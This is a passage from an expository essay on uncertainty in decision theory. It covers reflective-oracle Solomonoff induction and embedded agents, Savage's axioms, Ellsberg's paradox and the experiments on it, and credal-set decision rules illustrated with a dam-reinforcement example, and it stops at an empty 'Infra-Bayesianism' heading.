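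A predictor with a reflective oracle can belong to its own list of hypotheses. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that this also removes the weakness that Wyeth and Hutter found. Suppose every digit in an even place copies the one before it, while the digits in odd places follow no computable rule. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that follows the copying rule in the even places and uses the predictor's probabilities in the odd ones. This hypothesis is on the list because the predictor is. Its predictions differ from the predictor's only in the even places, so the usual bound limits the predictor's total log loss there, and the predictor must learn the rule.

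The argument extends to rules that involve chance. If a computable model specifies only that each digit has between a 40 and a 70 per cent chance of being 1, and the model is true, the predictor's probabilities will almost surely approach that range. An agent with a single prior can thus learn everything that a true but incomplete model specifies. But the result doesn't show that the predictor will find the correct probability within the range. If the digits came from freebits whose chances lay between those limits, Aaronson could accept Kusum's theorem and still call the remaining uncertainty Knightian.

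To use reflective oracles, Fallenstein and colleagues must make a large assumption about physics, namely that a program with access to the agent's own oracle could compute the laws of nature. Many different oracles satisfy the definition. When a game has several equilibria, each corresponds to a different oracle, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) concedes that assuming all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. It also notes that any probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. The prior therefore depends on the choice of oracle, which affects which worlds are included, as well as on the choice of language, which affects their weights.

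Some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though it can't determine when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter think this makes an AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underrated model of an embedded agent. Their main reservation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. The oracle allows the agent's list of possible worlds to include the agent itself, but it doesn't help an agent that is too small to store the list.

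### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a wider theory on the same foundation. Its agents, like joint AIXI, predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", including the agent, the way it learns, and any other agents. An agent therefore has credences about what it will do next and revises them as it watches itself act. Levi thought such credences useless for deliberation.

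Such an agent can learn about others from its own behaviour. Suppose two identical copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate. Each copy gains by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will refuse. Meulemans and colleagues' agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. Solomonoff's prior supports this reasoning, because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description than one in which every agent is different. Critics of evidential decision theory would object that the agent's choice does not cause its copy to cooperate.

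The theory's main results depend on what economists call a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's list includes the universe it lives in. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents in that universe are also learning. Meulemans and colleagues meet this condition by using a reflective oracle, which requires assumptions about physics and computing power. Under those assumptions, being part of the world is no longer an obstacle to predicting it. An agent with no reason to accept them has no guarantee that its list includes its own universe.

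### When a program stops predicting

An agent that uses Solomonoff's prior without a reflective oracle has to interpret the probability lost to programs that stop printing. No algorithm can identify and remove all these programs. The lost probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent means death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose that it could instead represent total ignorance of what comes next.

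Suppose a hypothesis gives a probability of 1/4 to the next digit being 0 and 1/4 to its being 1. On one interpretation, the missing 1/2 is the probability that no digit will come. On another, a digit will come, but the missing 1/2 could be split between 0 and 1 in any way, so the probability of a 1 is anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. The hypothesis then represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter value each policy by its lowest expected value over this set, which they calculate with the Choquet integral.

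Whether lost probability means death or ignorance can change what an agent should do. In one example, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but half the probability is lost each time the agent chooses it. The agent multiplies the first reward by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is then worth 1. If the lost probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, because the agent gets no reward after it dies. If the lost probability means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case, which is a reward of 1 at every later step because rewards in this world are never lower. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3 and is the better policy. An agent that rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 would value always choosing action 2 at 2.

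If rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst case is a reward of zero forever. The first two interpretations then both give AIXI's standard value. The ignorance interpretation has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate its values from below under conditions where this can fail for the other interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. They know of no strong argument that lost probability tends to match the chance of death, and they point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the lost probability, which would give the agent a single distribution again.

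## The case for a single probability distribution

Wyeth and Hutter's agent values each policy by its worst case over a credal set, which departs from the standard Bayesian view. According to that view, a coherent agent has a single probability for each claim it considers, or at least chooses as if it did. An agent with little evidence should still use a single probability rather than a range such as 0.5 to 3 per cent, but that probability should change easily when more evidence arrives.

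Bayesians support this claim with two theorems, one about the prices an agent would accept for bets and the other about its preferences among options of any kind. Anyone who rejects the claim has to reject at least one of their premises.

### The betting argument

Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti each developed a version of this argument in the 1920s and 1930s. It has four premises:

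- An agent's credence in a claim is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which it would either buy or sell a bet on that claim.
- An agent that would accept each of several bets separately would accept them all together.
- If the agent's prices break the rules of probability, someone can choose a set of bets that costs it money whatever happens.
- A rational agent does not leave itself open to a sure loss.

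Suppose the engineer places a value of 5 dollars on a bet that pays 100 dollars if the dam fails, and 98 dollars on a bet that pays 100 dollars if it survives. A bookmaker can sell her both for 103 dollars, and since exactly one will pay, she loses 3 dollars. If her prices had added up to 97 dollars, he could have bought both from her and made the same profit. Similar combinations of bets produce a sure loss if her prices break the other rules of probability. Prices that obey the rules can't lead to a sure loss, because the average gain from any set of bets, weighted by the probabilities the prices imply, is zero. A set of bets that lost money in every state would have a negative average.

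The third premise is a mathematical result, so the dispute is about the others. Most people never meet such a bookmaker, and offering a bet can change the credence it is meant to measure, as it does when someone is offered a bet on their own action. Ramsey thought the real fault was inconsistency. The engineer's two bets together are 100 dollars described differently, but she values them at 103, which is a mistake even if nobody exploits it.

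The assumption that she must have a single price for buying and selling is harder to defend. Suppose she would pay at most 50 cents for the bet on failure but would not sell it for less than 3 dollars. For the bet on survival, her limits are 97 and 99.50 dollars. If the bookmaker sells her both bets, he collects at most 97.50 dollars and pays out 100. If he buys both from her, he pays at least 102.50 and collects 100. Neither trade guarantees him a profit, even though her prices correspond to a range of probabilities of failure, from 0.5 to 3 per cent. The argument shows that her prices must not expose her to a certain loss, but not that she must have a single probability.

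A Bayesian can reply that people often can't refuse to bet. The owner has to reinforce the dam or leave it alone, and either choice is a gamble. But his choice shows only whether he acted as though the chance of failure was above or below 1.5 per cent. To show that the owner needs a single probability, the Bayesian has to show that all the owner's choices together must be consistent with one.

### Savage's theorem

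Savage tried to show this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A biography published by the University of St Andrews describes how he derived both a numerical probability and a utility, a numerical scale of how good outcomes are, from six basic axioms. The axioms concern an agent's preferences among acts, where an act is anything that gives a definite outcome in each state. In outline, they are:

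1. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are consistent, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to the choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
3. The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever state it is in.
4. Which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
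5. It prefers at least one outcome to another.
6. It can divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one part would not reverse a strict preference.

Savage proved that an agent satisfying these axioms chooses as if it had exactly one probability distribution and were maximising its expected utility. The distribution comes from comparing bets. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences. Suppose the engineer would rather win a prize if the dam fails than if the coin produces one of 20 named sequences, but would switch if there were 21. Her credence in failure is then between 1.95 and 2.05 per cent, and more tosses would narrow the range.

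The first axiom rules out an engineer who can't make such comparisons. She might say that she has no preference between the bet on the dam and the bet on the 20 sequences. If she were exactly indifferent, raising the dam prize from 100 to 101 dollars should make her prefer the bet on the dam. If she still has no preference, she hasn't ranked the two bets at all.

Bayesians warn that such gaps could cost her money. She might swap the 101-dollar bet on the dam for the bet on the coin, then swap that for a 100-dollar bet on the dam. Neither swap goes against a preference, but she ends up with a worse version of her original bet. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap. The warning therefore gives her a reason to take her earlier choices into account, but not to rank every option.

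The third axiom also matters, because an owner who would be ruined if his dam failed might pay more for a bet on failure than his credence justifies. He would need the money most in that case, which is also why people buy insurance. If the value of money depends on the state, different combinations of probability and utility can fit the same choices, so his choices alone don't reveal a unique credence.

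### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, challenged the sure-thing principle with an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. People choose between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 dollars | 0 |
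| C | 100 dollars | 0 | 100 dollars |
| D | 0 | 100 dollars | 100 dollars |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. A has a one-third chance of winning, while B's chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. D has a two-thirds chance, while C's could be anything from one third to one. Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion.

No single probability distribution fits these choices if all that matters is winning the money. Someone who prefers A to B must think red more likely than black, but preferring D to C means thinking "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow". Subtracting the chance of yellow from both sides makes black more likely than red, which is a contradiction. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same if the ball is yellow, as do C and D. If it isn't yellow, C pays the same as A, and D the same as B, so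 someone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out a way to remove the ambiguity. If people may choose which unknown colour to bet on, they can toss a fair coin to choose between black and yellow. Their chance of winning is then exactly one third, however many balls are black, so the bet is as good as a bet on red. They therefore have a good reason not to pay extra for red, but the coin toss doesn't help someone whose only alternative to red is black.

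The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) tries to reconcile the common choices with a single probability distribution. He argues that people may value chances themselves, and that each increase in the chance of winning may be worth less than the one before. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that the urn has 60 black balls or none, and values a chance of winning by its square root. A gives a known chance of one third, which is worth 0.58. B gives either no chance or a chance of two thirds, which are worth 0.41 on average. By the same calculation, D is worth 0.82 and C 0.79. The agent therefore chooses A and D despite having a single distribution over the urn's contents. However, it must care about its chances as well as what it wins, which many Bayesians would not want to grant.

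Ellsberg reported that some thoughtful people kept to their choices after he had shown them that those choices conflicted with the axioms, and that Savage was among them when Ellsberg last tested him. This makes it harder to claim that anyone who understands the sure-thing principle will accept it, though it doesn't refute the principle.

### Experiments on ambiguity

Ellsberg described his urns as thought experiments, and later researchers tested people's choices with real money. In *Ellsberg Revisited*, Halevy (2007) asked whether people dislike unknown probabilities or have trouble combining known ones. He had 142 people in Vancouver bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four urns, each holding ten red or black balls. Before each draw, they named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer generated a random offer, and they sold if it was above their price, so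 naming a false price could only hurt them. In the first round, 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars per urn, and in the second, 38 others could win 20.

| Contents of the urn | Average price, 2-dollar prize | Average price, 20-dollar prize |
|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| Unknown | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| Number of red balls chosen by lot from 0 to 10 | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| All red or all black, chosen by lot | 0.95 | 7.74 |

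People paid less for the unknown urn, as Ellsberg had predicted. But they also priced the last two urns lower, even though the chance of winning there is one half. Only 23 people gave the same price for all three urns with known chances, and 22 of them gave that price for the unknown urn too. Among the other 119, six priced the unknown urn the same as the first urn. So most people who disliked the unknown urn had also failed to reduce a two-stage lottery to a single probability, a mistake that has nothing to do with missing information.

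Later experiments found a weaker connection between ambiguity aversion and errors in combining known probabilities. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, almost a quarter of the participants who combined known probabilities correctly still treated unknown ones differently, and everyone in that quarter was among the more mathematically skilled participants. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most students and policy makers handled known two-stage lotteries correctly if the numbers were simple enough. Poor arithmetic therefore explains only some ambiguity aversion.

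Suspicion may explain some of the rest. Someone who thinks the experimenter has put few black balls in the urn to save money has a good Bayesian reason to avoid betting on black. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, took care to remove this suspicion. They replaced the urn with cards, let people watch a machine shuffle a practice deck, and randomly chose which bets would be played for money.

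They also varied the proportion of red cards to find where each person switched between betting on red and betting on black, and where the same person switched between "black or white" and "red or white". The sure-thing principle requires the two switching points to be equal, and someone who thinks black and white equally likely should switch at one third both times. An ambiguity-averse person should be willing to bet on red when the proportion is still below one third, but should reject "red or white" until it is above one third.

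About a third of the results were close to one third on both questions, compared with about 6 per cent if people had answered at random. A model in which people basically followed the sure-thing principle, but made slightly more errors in the ambiguity-averse direction, fitted the results well. In the third version of the experiment, 73 per cent of answers to the first question looked strongly ambiguity-averse, but only 48 per cent did on the second, so an experiment that asked only the first question would have found much more ambiguity aversion. Binmore and colleagues nevertheless warn against expecting stable behaviour, because answers changed between two versions that differed in wording and in who took part.

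*A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) reports a larger experiment in which people avoided an unknown urn even when it could not lower their chance of winning. The 708 American participants were offered a prize of 3 dollars if two balls drawn from the same urn matched in colour, with the first ball returned before the second draw. If a proportion *p* of the balls are red, the chance of a match is *p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. This is one half if the colours are equally common and higher otherwise, so an urn with unknown contents is at least as good as a fair coin toss. Yet 55 per cent valued the two-ball bet less than a simple bet with a known chance of one half. The average valuations were 101 cents for the two-ball bet and 118 cents for the simple one.

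Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake. They have some evidence that participants understood the bet, since a group of 179 valued it more when told the urn was more lopsided. But another group considered a two-ball bet on an urn whose contents would be chosen by lot, which has a known chance of winning of about 67 per cent. They valued it about as little as the ambiguous bet, so complexity seems to account for much of the effect. The experiment also could not rule out that some participants thought the urn's contents could change between draws.

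Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose that people dislike betting on their own ignorance when the answer seems knowable. If so, an engineer might avoid betting on a crack she could have inspected but accept the same odds on next year's rainfall. That may describe people well without being good advice. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* raises a related challenge for philosophers who defend ranges of probability. It argues that ambiguity aversion may not be desirable, though the main practical case for ranges requires it to be.

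### Savage's small worlds

Savage did not think his theory applied everywhere. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that a world is small, in his sense, if it is always feasible to look before leaping. In a large world, some decisions have to wait until the situation arises. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (Probability Management, 2020), by Savage's son, quotes Savage's remark that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or play chess by the principle of looking before one leaps. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world.

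The restriction arises because the theorem requires an agent to rank every act, and there is an act for every way of assigning outcomes to states. With ten states and three outcomes, there are 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, acts, and adding an eleventh state triples the number. Some are bizarre, such as one that leaves the valley dry if the dam collapses and floods it if the dam holds. No engineer ranks all these acts individually, though she might follow a rule that implies a ranking of them all.

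An agent that can't list the states has a deeper problem, because it can't describe the acts it is supposed to rank. An engineer in 1930 could have satisfied all six axioms for the states she knew, but the resulting distribution would have covered only those states. The theorem would have assigned a probability to a catch-all hypothesis only if she could also compare acts whose outcomes depended on it.

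Bayesians can reasonably answer that every model leaves something out, and that a small world can be a good enough approximation to a large one. Someone betting on a well-made die can ignore most of the universe. But deciding whether a simplification is good enough requires a judgement about what lies outside the model, and that judgement can't be derived from the axioms. The laboratory experiments show how easily a small world can become large, because someone who suspects a trick is uncertain about more than the urn.

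### Is a vague credence only poor introspection?

The researcher Nate Soares has defended using single probabilities even when agents can't list every possibility. He treats the failure to foresee an event as a failure of prediction that an ordinary credence can allow for. Someone estimating the chance of a cure for Alzheimer's disease within seventy years can ask whether most surprises would make a cure easier or harder, and adjust the estimate up or down. If neither seems more likely, the estimate stays the same, but the person should expect to revise it more as the years pass.

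Soares treats a credence that spans a range as a failure of introspection. His example is a coin that may be biased. A friend, whom he calls Sir Percy, can say only that his credence in heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Sir Percy is offered two bets that cost 50 cents each, one paying $1.10 for heads and the other $1.10 for tails. Anyone with a single credence will want at least one. With a credence of one half, for example, each bet has an expected gain of 1.10/2 − 0.50, or 5 cents.

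Sir Percy judges each bet by its lowest expected value over his range, a rule called maxmin expected utility. If the chance of heads is 0.4, the bet on heads is worth 0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50, an expected loss of 6 cents. The bet on tails is equally bad if the chance of heads is 0.6. He therefore refuses both bets when they are offered separately, which no single credence in heads would allow, but accepts them together because he then pays $1 and is certain to get $1.10 back.

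Soares thinks Sir Percy should act on the middle of his range unless he has some reason to favour one end. People can't read off their credences to many decimal places, any more than they can name the minute when a particular tyrannosaur was born. Soares would be comfortable saying that it lived between 66 and 67 million years ago, but less comfortable as the range narrowed. If the world's survival depended on choosing a minute with an even chance of being too early or too late, he would still choose as well as he could. He thinks the discomfort reflects a mind's limited precision and is not evidence of a second kind of uncertainty.

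This would be right if everyone had an exact credence but could read it only roughly, like a temperature on a thermometer marked in whole degrees. But people may not have exact credences. The engineer might answer 1 per cent when asked how many such dams fail and 2 per cent when asked about this one's weaknesses, and there may be nothing in her brain that makes either answer her real credence. Soares acknowledges that people's judgements shift with mood and wording, and that they may never have had a precise prior. In that case, better introspection would not reveal a number, and the range could accurately report what she believes.

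His argument then has to be that the engineer must give advice, so she might as well settle on a number. But the middle of her range depends on which average she uses. The arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 3 per cent is 1.75 per cent, which favours reinforcing the dam. The geometric mean is about 1.2 per cent, which favours leaving it alone. Soares suggests averaging over the credences she thinks she ought to have, but this requires her to weight them, and she may be no better at stating those weights than at stating a single probability.

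Choosing a midpoint lets the engineer give advice but doesn't make that advice better founded. At 1.2 per cent, the expected loss from leaving the dam alone is 24 million dollars, compared with 30 million for reinforcing it, and a Bayesian might say that a choice so close to the threshold hardly matters. It would matter more if the right figure were different. At 3 per cent, leaving the dam alone would cost an expected 30 million more than reinforcing it, and at 0.5 per cent, reinforcing would cost 20 million more.

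### Coherent people who disagree

Even if she settles on a single prior, neither theorem determines which one she should choose. Her starting credence of 1 in 100 and her colleague's of 1 in 400 are both coherent. For a bet that pays 100 dollars if the dam fails, her fair price is one dollar and his is 25 cents. A bookmaker could buy the bet from him and sell it to her, making 75 cents whether or not the dam fails. Together they are sure to lose money, but neither is sure to lose individually, so the betting argument gives neither of them a reason to change credence.

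In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. If each knows the other's current credence in a claim, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, their credences must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. So if the engineer and her colleague are coherent and still disagree when they know each other's credences in this way, they must have started from different priors. Economists often assume a common prior, but Savage's axioms don't imply one. Without that assumption, uncertainty can remain Knightian in the sense that informed people never agree on a probability, although each of them has one.

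Coherence doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from experience either. An engineer could give every dam a 90 per cent chance of failing this year and treat their failures as independent. If 10,000 of them survived, she would still give the next one 90 per cent, and no bookmaker could find an inconsistency in her odds. She would also have expected her forecasts to be well calibrated, because her probabilities implied about 9,000 failures among those 10,000 dams. Her confidence in her calibration follows from her prior, so it isn't evidence for that prior.

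Only a record of forecasts and results can show whether she is calibrated, and that record takes a long time to build when failures are rare. Suppose she gives each of fifty independent dams a 2 per cent chance of failing, and none of them fails. The probability of that result is about 36 per cent if she is right, and about 78 per cent if each dam's real chance of failing is 0.5 per cent. Fifty dams without a failure therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only about two, whereas her prior and her colleague's differed by a factor of four.

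## Sets of probabilities and the decision rules that use them

An engineer who has no good reason to prefer her own prior to her colleague's could keep both, and the priors in between. Together they would form a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion about everything, and the committee has a definite view only where its members agree.

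Suppose the members' estimates of the chance that a small, badly worn dam will fail run from 0.1 to 0.4. The lowest figure is the lower probability of failure and the highest is its upper probability. Survival has a lower probability of 0.6 and an upper probability of 0.9, because the member who is most confident of failure is least confident of survival. The two lower probabilities add up to 0.7, whereas in a single distribution the probabilities of failure and survival would add up to 1. Chau and colleagues point out that someone with a single distribution who has little confidence in a claim must have a lot in its opposite, even with hardly any evidence either way.

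The lower expectation of a choice is the lowest expected value that any probability distribution in the set gives it. If failure would cost 10 million dollars, leaving the dam alone has an expected cost between 1 and 4 million, so its lower expectation is a loss of 4 million.

When evidence arrives, the engineer updates each distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule. If she finds seepage, and every distribution makes seepage four times as likely in a dam that will fail as in one that won't, the range for the probability of failure moves from 0.1–0.4 to about 0.31–0.73.

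The ranges leave out some of what the members agree on. The range for failure within ten years may overlap the range for failure within fifty, although every member assigns failure within fifty years at least as high a probability. The Encyclopedia therefore treats the whole set as the agent's state of belief, and the ranges only as summaries of it.

### Choosing for one dam

Reinforcing this dam would cost 3 million dollars and remove the risk of failure. An owner with a single probability of failure would reinforce the dam if that probability was above 0.3. If his probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.4, he needs another rule, because some are below 0.3 and others are above it.

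Under maxmin expected utility, the rule Sir Percy used for his coin, the owner picks the choice whose lowest expected utility across his set of probabilities is highest. The expected cost of leaving the dam alone could be as high as 4 million, and reinforcing it costs 3 million, so he reinforces it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences lead to this rule. Their agent can still rank any two acts, as Savage required, but may prefer to hedge.

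An oversized insurance policy illustrates hedging. The policy costs 5 million and pays 20 million if the dam fails. If the owner leaves the dam alone and buys the policy, his expected cost is between 1 and 4 million, which by maxmin is no better than leaving the dam alone uninsured. But if he tosses a fair coin to decide whether to buy, his expected cost is 2.5 million whether or not the dam fails. He therefore prefers the toss to either buying or not buying, which nobody with a single probability would do.

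Gilboa and Schmeidler allow for this with an axiom called uncertainty aversion: an agent that is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. They also weaken the independence axiom, a relative of Savage's sure-thing principle. In their version, the preference between two acts has to stay the same after each is mixed with a third act only when the third has the same result in every state and so can't serve as a hedge. Together with more familiar axioms, these two imply that the agent chooses as if it had one credal set and ranked acts by their lower expectations.

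The theorem derives the set from the agent's choices, so the set may reflect caution as well as lack of evidence. An owner whose evidence allows any probability from 0.05 to 0.6 might choose as if the range were 0.1 to 0.4.

The economist Truman Bewley dropped the requirement that an agent can rank any two options. His agent gives up the status quo only for an option that is better in expectation under every probability in the set. If the status quo is to leave the dam alone, the owner does nothing, because at a 0.1 chance of failure the work would cost 3 million to avoid an expected loss of 1 million. But if he had already signed a contract for the work and could cancel it free of charge, he would go ahead, because at a 0.4 chance of failure cancelling would save 3 million but leave him with an expected loss of 4 million.

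Two owners with identical dams and identical evidence could thus do opposite things because of a signature. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that ranking every option on weak evidence goes beyond what the evidence supports. This gives the owner good reason to have no preference between the two choices, but no reason to favour the one that happened to come first.

Savage had suggested a different rule, minimax regret, in 1954. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best available choice. If the chance of failure is 0.4, leaving the dam alone costs 1 million more than reinforcing it. If the chance is 0.1, reinforcing costs 2 million more than leaving it alone. The owner picks the choice whose largest regret is smaller, so he leaves the dam alone. He would do the same if he used the middle of the range, 0.25, as the chance of failure.

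| Rule | What the owner compares (millions of dollars) | Leave alone | Reinforce | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | Highest expected cost | 4 | 3 | Reinforce |
| Bewley's rule | Expected cost for each member | 1 to 4 | 3 | Keep the status quo (leave alone) |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 1 | 2 | Leave alone |
| Midpoint | Expected cost at 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | Leave alone |

The minimax regret result is fragile. It comes from comparing each choice with the best one for a given probability of failure. An owner could instead compare each choice with the best one given whether the dam actually fails. Leaving the dam alone then has a regret of 7 million if it fails, and reinforcing it has a regret of 3 million if it would have survived anyway. The largest expected regrets are 2.8 million for leaving it alone and 2.7 million for reinforcing it, so the owner narrowly prefers to reinforce.

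Adding an option that the owner rejects can also change his choice. If the oversized policy is available, buying it is the best choice at a probability of 0.4, with an expected cost of 1 million. The largest regret is then 3 million for leaving the dam alone without the policy, 3 million for buying the policy, and still 2 million for reinforcing. The owner therefore reinforces the dam, which he would have left alone if the insurer had not offered the policy.

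### Elga's two bets

Sir Percy refused two bets that together guaranteed a gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, had already based a general argument against credal sets on such a pair. Bet A loses 10 dollars if a claim is true and wins 15 if it is false. Bet B wins 15 dollars if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. The agent knows that she will be offered A and then B, and that she will learn nothing about the claim in between. Taking both guarantees her a gain of 5 dollars.

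With a single credence, she would again want at least one of the bets. But suppose her set of credences runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Her expected gain then ranges from −$5 to $12.50 on A and from −$7.50 to $10 on B. If she may refuse a bet whenever some credences in her set give it a positive expected gain and others a negative one, she may refuse both.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this. If the agent bets at the midpoint of her range, her odds are as exact as those of someone with a single probability, which defeats the purpose of having a range. She could instead drop the probabilities under which her first choice wasn't the best one. But then someone who put on a poncho while unsure whether it would rain would have to become more confident of rain because she was wearing it.

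She could also plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once Sally has refused A, accepting or refusing B has the same consequences for her as if she had never been offered A. He can't see why refusing B should be irrational after she has refused A but acceptable if A was never offered.

Elga originally included maxmin among the rules that allow an agent to refuse both bets, A and B, but withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A maxmin agent who thinks ahead sees that if she accepts A, she will also want B, because B turns a possible expected loss into a certain gain. If she refuses A, she will refuse B and gain nothing. She therefore accepts both.

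Thinking ahead doesn't help an agent who applies Bewley's rule one choice at a time. Even after she accepted A, adding B would lower her expected utility under some of the probabilities in her set. A plan to take both bets has higher expected utility than a plan to take neither under every probability in the set, but she would have to stick to the plan when B was offered, and Elga denies that plans can bind Sally in this way.

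Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets, because he thought the agent need not judge them by the same member of the set. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with a credal set can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion. Elga admits that he has no further argument for his main premise, that a rational agent must accept at least one bet, and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. The 5 dollars are a real loss, so the example is a good reason to prefer some decision rules to others, but a much weaker reason to think that the agent's evidence must support a single number.

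### Where the edges come from

The maxmin owner reinforces his dam because the upper end of the range is 0.4. If it were 0.29, he would leave the dam alone. So an engineer who couldn't justify a single probability has to justify an endpoint instead, and near the threshold she needs to be just as precise.

An agent could replace her range of probabilities with a set of possible ranges, but that set would have edges too. She could also give each figure in her range a probability, but she could then average the figures into a single probability. If she thought every figure from 0.1 to 0.4 equally likely, the average would be 0.25.

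The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. A model of the tides has to include the Moon, but a model for aiming a cannon doesn't. This is a fair reply when any reasonable edges would lead to the same decision. If reinforcement cost $500,000, the owner would reinforce under all four rules whether the range started at 0.08 or 0.1. The reply is less helpful when reinforcement costs $3 million and the experts disagree about whether the upper edge is 0.28 or 0.4.

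The evidence sometimes determines the bounds of a set of probabilities. Ellsberg's urn holds between 0 and 60 black balls, and the bounds of Aaronson's sets of quantum states depend on what anyone could have measured. No comparable evidence bounds the probability that a particular dam will fail.

Widening the range until nobody could object doesn't solve the problem. With a range of 0 to 1, a maxmin owner would pay up to 10 million dollars for reinforcement, and no evidence would change his mind. Probabilities in the set that start at 0 or 1 stay there whatever happens, and others always fill the space between them, so the range never narrows, which philosophers call belief inertia.

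The statistician Peter Walley saw inertia as a natural result of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that a slightly narrower range can lead to reasonable conclusions. If the range starts at 0.01 to 0.99, ten independent signs of trouble, each four times as likely in a dam that will fail as in one that won't, raise its lower end above 0.9999. But someone still has to choose the 0.01, and that choice matters a great deal when there are only one or two signs.

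### When learning widens the range

Evidence can make a range wider. The seepage replaced a range of 0.1 to 0.4 with a wider one of 0.31 to 0.73. In a more troubling case, called dilation, the range widens whatever the agent learns. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) examines when this happens, and the philosopher Roger White later made dilation famous with an example about a coin.

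In a version of White's example, an engineer's credence that a buried river channel runs under a dam spans the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. A surveyor who knows the truth paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes the true answer, "channel" or "no channel", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "channel" facing up.

Before the toss, every member of the engineer's set gave heads a probability of exactly one half. Now the coin shows heads only if there is a channel, so each member's credence in heads equals its credence in a channel, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. If "no channel" had landed face up, the coin would show heads only if there was no channel, and the range would be the same.

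White objects that the engineer knew in advance what her credence in heads would become, so she should have had it from the start. Defenders of credal sets reply that each member's credence in heads before the toss equals its expected credence afterwards, as it should. The two results also lead to different sets, even though the range for heads is the same. After "channel", the members that assign the highest probability to a channel also assign the highest probability to heads, and after "no channel" they assign the lowest. Experts with precise but different credences about the channel would also agree about the coin beforehand and disagree afterwards, without any of them making a mistake.

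Dilation can still be costly. Suppose the engineer has 40 dollars and can spend it all on a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the coin shows heads. Before she looks at the coin, the ticket's expected value is 50 dollars under every probability in her set, so she wants to buy it. After she looks, its lower expectation is 20 dollars, whichever word she sees, so under maxmin she keeps her money.

If she has to look before buying, she can plan to buy the ticket whatever she sees. Every member values that plan at 50 dollars, but she will abandon it as soon as she looks. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. If she foresees it, she should be willing to pay up to 10 dollars to buy the ticket without looking. Elga notes in his correction that maxmin can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) observe in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian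 inference* that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore two remedies for dilation: excluding sets that can dilate and changing how an agent revises its set.

### Infra-Bayesianism

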